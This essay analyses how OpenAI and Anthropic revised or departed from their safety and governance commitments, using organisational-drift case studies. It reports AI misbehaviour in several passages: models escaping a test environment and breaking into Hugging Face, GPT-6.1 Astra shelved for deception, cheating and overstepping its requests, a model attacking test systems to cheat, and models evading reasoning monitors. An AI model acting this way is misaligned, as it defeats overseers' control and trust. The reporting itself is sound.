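Some published policies are just for show, but a gap between policy and practice does not prove that anyone intended it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some gaps were deliberate and others developed unintentionally.

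A policy adopted for show can also become actual practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had formally adopted a new budgeting method but did not use it. To keep up appearances, the agency needed people who understood the method, and many of them believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to use it. The weak American employment-discrimination law of 1964 grew strong in a similar way, on a much larger scale. Meyer and Rowan allow for something like this, arguing that people who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's ceremonies also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

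Wells Fargo employees used the bank's own language to criticise its sales methods. One Arizona manager complained that district managers were teaching branches to sell several accounts at once on the basis of "false customer needs". Such complaints changed very little for years, but they mattered when the board assigned blame. The board fired senior people who had driven the sales pressure and gave credit to leaders who had challenged the goals in good faith.

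Internal objections also led to one reform before the scandal became national news. In 2014 the bank stopped circulating its sales rankings, after regional leaders criticised the culture of shaming that the rankings created. It kept the sales goals until September 2016, and announced their end five days after settling with federal regulators.

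## What happened to OpenAI's founding commitments?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders did not want a company that answered to shareholders to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By 2026 OpenAI was running its business through a for-profit company and preparing for a stock market listing.

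The table lists what happened to OpenAI's promises, including reinterpretations, honest revisions and departures. A departure is a change that the original promise gives no grounds for.

| Commitment | Made | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need for financial return | 2015 | OpenAI admitted investors in 2019 and uncapped their returns in 2025 | Revision, then departure |
| Open research | 2015 | OpenAI published less for safety reasons, then for competitive ones | Revision, then departure |
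| AGI that benefits all of humanity | 2018 | The words remain, but now also justify mass-market products and huge data centres | Reinterpretation |
| Primary duty to humanity | 2018 | The words remain, but outside safety decisions directors may weigh profit against the mission | Partial departure |
| Help for a rival close to AGI | 2018 | The words remain, and OpenAI has never publicly acted on them | Untested |
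| Cap on investors' profit | 2019 | OpenAI removed it in 2025 | Departure |
| 20% of computing power for alignment | 2023 | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year | Departure |

### A nonprofit that needed billions

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Sam Altman and Elon Musk had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The donations eventually came to $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former employees opposing OpenAI's later restructuring.

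In 2017 Altman still explained OpenAI's nonprofit form by saying that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". According to OpenAI's later account, the founders were discussing a for-profit company late that year because computing power would cost far more than they could raise in donations.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

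The 2019 structure was a defensible revision. The founders could have foreseen that they would need money, but probably not how much, and they announced the change publicly and replaced the old promise with several fairly strong ones. But OpenAI also declared that it was committed to its mission, "legally and personally", "regardless of how the world evolves", which made it harder to justify later changes by citing new circumstances.

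### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. It also stated in its original certificate of incorporation that it would seek to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

The announcement originally included a safety condition, however. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release, which said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. The phrase on OpenAI's page now ends at "as possible". It is unclear when or why "safely" disappeared, and the cause may just be careless editing. Its absence hurts OpenAI's case, because the original wording gave the company a reason to withhold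 dangerous work.

The founders privately meant something narrower by the "open" in OpenAI's name than many readers assumed. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI published the email eight years later.

OpenAI announced in its Charter of April 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. It acted on this in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November. Up to this point, the changes look like an honest revision.

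The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods. OpenAI attributed this to safety and "the competitive landscape". Its Charter had said that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but had not given competition as a reason, although competition would predictably tempt OpenAI to keep its methods secret. The change was a partial departure from the Charter, since OpenAI still released two models in August 2025 whose weights anyone could download.

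### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter makes two unusually strong promises. The first is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The second concerns a race to AGI that leaves too little time for safety. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

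Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and puts its own chance at 20%. The promise seems to apply. If OpenAI instead puts its own chance at 70%, it can keep competing on the grounds that the rival is not ahead. OpenAI makes both estimates and also decides whether the rival is careful enough, so outsiders cannot easily show that it has broken the promise. Keeping the promise would also be enormously expensive.

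OpenAI could also escape the promise by claiming to have reached AGI first. It released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Read literally, that would mean no rival could ever trigger the promise. The phrase was probably marketing, but AGI is so loosely defined that OpenAI could easily declare the promise obsolete.

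### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

The last three words matter because, if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never fulfilled even this pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere.

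This is the clearest departure. The pledge had a specific amount and a deadline, and the pressure behind the change, demand for the computers from other teams, was easy to foresee. OpenAI neither announced a change nor replaced the pledge with an equivalent one. Other researchers at the company continued to work on alignment, but the pledge was about how much computing power they would have.

### November 2023: could the nonprofit use its control?

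The nonprofit's control ultimately depended on its board's power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, was among them. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

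Resource dependence explains this well. The nonprofit had legal control of the company, but the company depended on its employees' skills and Microsoft's computers, and could lose both. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a reasonable reading of the Charter, under which OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, but hardly anyone who worked there was willing to act on it.

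Altman's firing was not simply a contest between mission and profit. A law firm's investigation concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety, the pace of development or finances. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the dispute was about a more basic problem, because directors can't check whether a company is following its mission if they can't rely on what they are told. The directors might also have kept more support if they had explained their decision. Even so, later directors will have learned that they could lose the company if they use their main power, which is to fire the chief executive.

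### The restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investment would reportedly become debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. The open letter from Not For Private Gain cites reports that recent investors had made removing the profit cap a condition of their investment. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a $40 billion round, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

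Under these terms, OpenAI might have had to repay $6.6 billion and do without another $20 billion if it kept its old promises. Its managers could then truthfully say that the company could not afford its founding structure, but they had agreed to the terms that made keeping it so expensive.

On 27 December 2024 the board proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit, which was set up to govern AGI, would have become an ordinary, though very rich, grant-making foundation that held shares and did charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

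The board reversed course on 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control, though OpenAI would still remove the caps. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) called the plan part of a "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission" and said its founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That sentence does not appear in the 2015 announcement, which does include the words about financial return. By presenting the later wording as the founding mission, the letter understates how much the stated mission had changed.

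OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Directors must put the mission first in decisions about safety and security, but on other matters, such as lobbying, they can weigh it against shareholders' interests. The primary duty to humanity therefore still applies to part of the company's work. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

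### What the nonprofit gave up with the cap

Under the old structure the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps. It now has 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, and no claim on the excess. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so suppose that together they would have let everyone else take out at most $2 trillion:

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part, old structure | Nonprofit's part, new structure |
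|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these invented figures, the nonprofit does much better under the new structure if OpenAI becomes merely one of the world's most valuable companies. It does much worse if OpenAI becomes something larger. (It also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would raise the last figure by an undisclosed amount. Critics worry that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.)

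OpenAI capped investors' returns in case its profits became extremely large. In 2020 Altman said that a successful AGI developer might capture almost unlimited wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Giving the nonprofit a larger share of ordinary profits doesn't replace that protection, so removing the cap was a departure, even if the nonprofit ends up richer.

### "Safely", and the principles of 2026

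OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax filing. In the filing for 2023, it described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, which OpenAI submitted in November 2025, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than the many critics who read it as an admission supposed, because the shorter sentence had been in the Charter since 2018 and was already in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. A line in a tax form binds nobody, and the Charter still commits OpenAI to "safe and beneficial AGI". The removal of the phrase about financial return in the same edit is arguably more revealing, because the phrase was plainly untrue by then. OpenAI rewrote the statement to fit its behaviour, as the hospital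 trustees in Boston did with their amendment, though with far less legal effect.

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new list of five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It kept the mission sentence but left out the duty to humanity and the promise to assist a rival. The nearest replacement for that promise is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. The document sets no condition that would trigger this collaboration and doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing.

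The list also gives commercial decisions a place in the mission. Altman explains OpenAI's purchases of "huge amounts of compute" and its data centres around the world by its belief in universal prosperity. This reinterpretation has some logic, since people can hardly benefit from an AI they cannot use. But OpenAI once used its mission to justify limits on commerce and now uses it to justify more commerce. The Decoder points out that OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course in the fifth principle. Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet the post does not mention the omitted promise.

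The new principles did not repeal the old Charter. OpenAI's website still carried it in full on 24 June 2026, including the promise to assist a rival, and the attorneys general had required the new company to adopt it as the principles by which it pursues its mission. But the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that the assistance promise would need to be there to bind the company legally. Altman's newer list shows which parts of the Charter he now chooses to emphasise.

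### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI's defence is that it has changed its means but not its purpose. In its Charter, OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources", and it thought it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out. Donations could not pay for that. When OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, it argued that the new structure would raise the capital the mission required and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. If OpenAI had kept its 2015 promises to the letter, it might now be a small institute with no influence.

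Much of this is right, and it justifies the 2019 change fairly well. Critics answer that building AGI was only ever one way to serve the mission. Brockman once said, "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If so, the need for capital justifies changing the structure only when OpenAI's own success is better for the world than a rival's. The Charter includes a promise to assist a rival because the founders could imagine that OpenAI's success might not be better.

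The capped-profit structure had already brought in more than $10 billion from Microsoft. By 2024 investors wanted better terms, and OpenAI may well have been unable to match its competitors' spending without agreeing to them. But this reason appeals to competition, which the Charter named as a danger in 2018. Treating OpenAI's position at the front of the field as part of the mission is a form of goal displacement.

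### The safety commitments in 2026

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it, making a unilateral commitment partly conditional on what rivals did. OpenAI could now relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI first had to confirm that the risk had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

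The framework was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating the model.

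At the end of the same month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. Neither side disputes that senior staff in separate teams are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It is unclear whether any group below Jain still assesses the risks together. NASA's experience suggests that such a group's budget and authority matter more than its name, but there is little public information about either.

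On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the framework's highest cyber risk level. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether a partial pause was enough depends on whether the new controls counted as those safeguards, which was for OpenAI to decide.

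The slowdown was still substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, while its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold for longer. New monitoring took up roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covered, a figure unrelated to the 20% pledged in 2023. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought this slowdown might be the first by a leading laboratory because of what its own AI could do.

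OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning, with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited to a small group. In one test, researchers gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mainly when researchers had instructed them to try.

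So OpenAI kept a difficult promise here, at least in large part. Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. The motives were probably mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks the effort was legitimate and also that more researchers would have left without a pause.

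On 18 August, while this was going on, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. It argued that models had become dangerous during training as well as after release, and that the existing rules did not cover this well enough. The framework's original authors could accept that reason, and the new monitoring is stricter than the old. But a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to cost it money, and readers will need the finished text to judge whether OpenAI has revised the framework or departed from it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted capabilities into "High" and "Critical".

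The best evidence for OpenAI came on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking with them. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) adds that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up a valuable product over a fault that customers might not have noticed for some time.

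Cancelling GPT-6.1 was a limited sacrifice, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and its next successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The framework's High and Critical levels measure dangerous capabilities, not honesty, so the decision on GPT-6.1 seems to have depended more on the judgement of the people in charge than on any published threshold that would bind their successors.

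## Did Anthropic break its pledge to pause?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework from any AI company, and it included a pledge to stop developing and releasing stronger models if the safeguards for them weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. There is no public evidence that it ever carried on when the pledge required a pause, so in the narrowest sense it withdrew the pledge without breaking it. Whether the withdrawal was drift depends on how firm the pledge had been, why Anthropic dropped it and what replaced it.

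### How the pledge worked

The policy consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

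Suppose testers found in March that a new model had passed a threshold, and engineers needed until June to finish the safeguards. Anthropic would have had to hold the model back for three months, and the prospect of that delay would have given managers a reason to start on the safeguards early. Anthropic wanted this pressure, and it also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

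The policy worked fairly well at ASL-3. Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025, and when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied them as a precaution. To comply, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also had some small lapses. It admits on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

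A more awkward change came in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, when it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic lowered the requirement just as it had to start meeting it.

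### The exception for reckless rivals

The pledge always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a situation in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Hardly any ordinary competitor would have fit that description.

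The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. The other developer no longer had to be malicious or on the verge of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

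Anthropic did not draw attention to the wider exception. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and its changelog for that version does not list the exception. The pledge had therefore become much weaker against competitive pressure 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

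### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. The table shows what each version required if Anthropic had a highly capable model without adequate safeguards:

| Situation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Pause | Delay, for as long as the lead lasts |
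| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the safeguards and lobby for regulation | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are | Pause | Pause | No duty to delay |

The last row shows the main change, which is that pausing is no longer the default. Anthropic used to need a reason not to pause, but now it has a duty to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It expects to lack enough information in many cases. The first row will probably seldom apply either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

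These duties cover only models that Anthropic considers "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The previous policy also had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold, though it had already started to publish reports on the same risk voluntarily.

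Anthropic also stopped promising future security that it could not be sure of achieving. Instead, it now recommends that the whole industry adopt strong protection against theft by hostile states. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept a senior officer in charge of the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures.

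Anthropic made two main additions. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier internal ones and giving its reasons for going ahead. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it called "not hard commitments". Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. People inside Anthropic's own governance decide whether both conditions apply. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

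### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, according to the changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified that Anthropic could still pause when no rule required it. Version 3.2 (29 April) strengthened outside oversight by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

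Version 3.4 (8 July) was more mixed. Anthropic now had to disclose when it redacted a public report, but it no longer had to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees would see the full report, and the rest would get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said that a growing company has to restrict highly sensitive information. The change also leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

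The July revision also changed the threshold for automated AI research, for the second time since February. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the old trend might continue. This is a coherent definition of runaway progress, but it means an AI could already be doing an enormous amount of research before the duties to delay or seek outside review apply.

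Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part was the threshold for automated research, the strictest remaining duties now apply.

### Were Anthropic's reasons good ones?

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the others lose their ability to do safety research. This is the "others would do it anyway" argument, and Anthropic passes at least one of the tests for it, because it offered in writing to hold back if its rivals did.

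Anthropic's support for binding rules is harder to assess. Williams and Freund thought in March that its lobbying fell short of what its own logic required. In October the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later Amodei argued that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

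The competition argument is weakest on timing. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The old exception covered that situation, so Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception when a careless rival appeared. Williams and Freund reply that this would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own extra risk was small, even when it wasn't. Anthropic can still make that argument under version 3.0, but it now needs its board and trustees to agree.

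A second reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. The problem is real, and it gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. But uncertainty about danger is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had treated it that way at ASL-3. The new threshold for automated research has been no clearer, and in July Anthropic admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

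The third reason was that governments had been slow to act and no single company could achieve the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". This was probably true, but in the 2023 policy Anthropic had promised to stop if it couldn't achieve such security. Under that policy, an unattainable safeguard was a reason to pause. It justifies dropping the pause only if stopping alone would do more harm than good, so the third reason depends on the first.

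### Who thought the pledge was binding?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had given them good reason to do so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began by describing itself as "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

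Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that rivals' behaviour might lead it to drop key commitments. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so he could not give in to the Sirens. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

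Both sides describe the same document accurately. The footnotes showed that the pledge was conditional, but someone who read only the opening or the 2024 announcement would not have known that. A company that benefits when people believe its pledge is unconditional, for example when it recruits people who care about safety, has some responsibility to correct them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think a company that reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards has three options: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the exception, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the third because they think openly admitting a limit is better than making a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

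This is a good argument against keeping an empty promise, but it assumes that the promise was empty. The public pledge gave Anthropic a reason to pause, since breaking it would have brought heavy criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators. Williams and Freund acknowledge that publishing a report that admits a high risk would cause much less trouble. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

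### Drift or honest revision?

Anthropic wrote an exception for rivals into the first version of the policy, so it clearly foresaw the pressure. The decision was not fully independent, because the chief executive and the officer in charge propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent is not required. Anthropic also gained from the change, which freed it from a potentially very expensive obligation.

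Anthropic gave better notice of its policy change in 2026 than in 2024. It published its reasons and described the change as a departure from the previous policy, but only on the day the new version took effect, so the public had no chance to object beforehand. The replacement is weaker than the original pledge because Risk Reports give outsiders more information but do not stop a release.

The 2023 policy was meant to keep catastrophic risk low, and its authors would have accepted an exception for a reckless rival. They would have had less reason to accept dropping the default of pausing before such a rival appeared. Removing the pause was therefore drift, although Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards and was more candid than companies usually are when they withdraw a promise.

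### How Anthropic has treated its new goals

Under the new policy, outsiders can at least compare dated goals with results. On its roadmap page, Anthropic (2026) logs each change, and it keeps the old wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). These are the goals from February that had closed by late October:

| Goal | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April | Met, logged on 2 April |
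| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Met on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Declared met on 8 July |
| Beat outside testers at finding ways past the safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Check that Claude's training follows its published principles | 1 October | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |

The fourth goal has the most convincing evidence. Anthropic built an automated system to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with the best entries from people it paid to find flaws. The system won 23 of 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of classifier, and tied the other. The system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for people. Anthropic ran and judged the contest itself, but it met the standard it had set in February, nearly three months early.

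Anthropic did less well on the last goal. It kept its public principles up to date and tested the model against them, but it tried to break its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed, which is a sensible reason to stop. But Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline without setting a new one, which left the alignment part of the roadmap with no dated goal.

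Anthropic also changed some of its goals. It moved one security deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free people for other security work, and then reported that it had "broadly achieved" the project, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. In July it relaxed a promise to publish changes to Claude's principles within 90 days. The 90 days now start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the changed principles, rather than when it updates them internally. Anthropic called this a clarification. None of these changes is serious, and the log makes them easy to find, but nearly all of them gave the company more leeway.

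### What outsiders made of the Risk Reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments using unpublished material the company supplied. Anthropic did not have to arrange this, because it judged its models to be below the level at which review is compulsory. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) found the evidence on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work "generally clearly represented", though some parts needed more analysis.

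METR was more critical of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This doesn't mean the risk was high. METR's objection matters because the reports were supposed to make up for the lost pause by letting outsiders check Anthropic's reasoning, and METR was one of the first to check an important part of it.

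The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covered an unreleased model as well as public ones. It also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review but had not, and thought it should next time.

### The delay of November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic was still arguing that a pause by one laboratory would merely change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such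 a close race. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic could extend the delay in January. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

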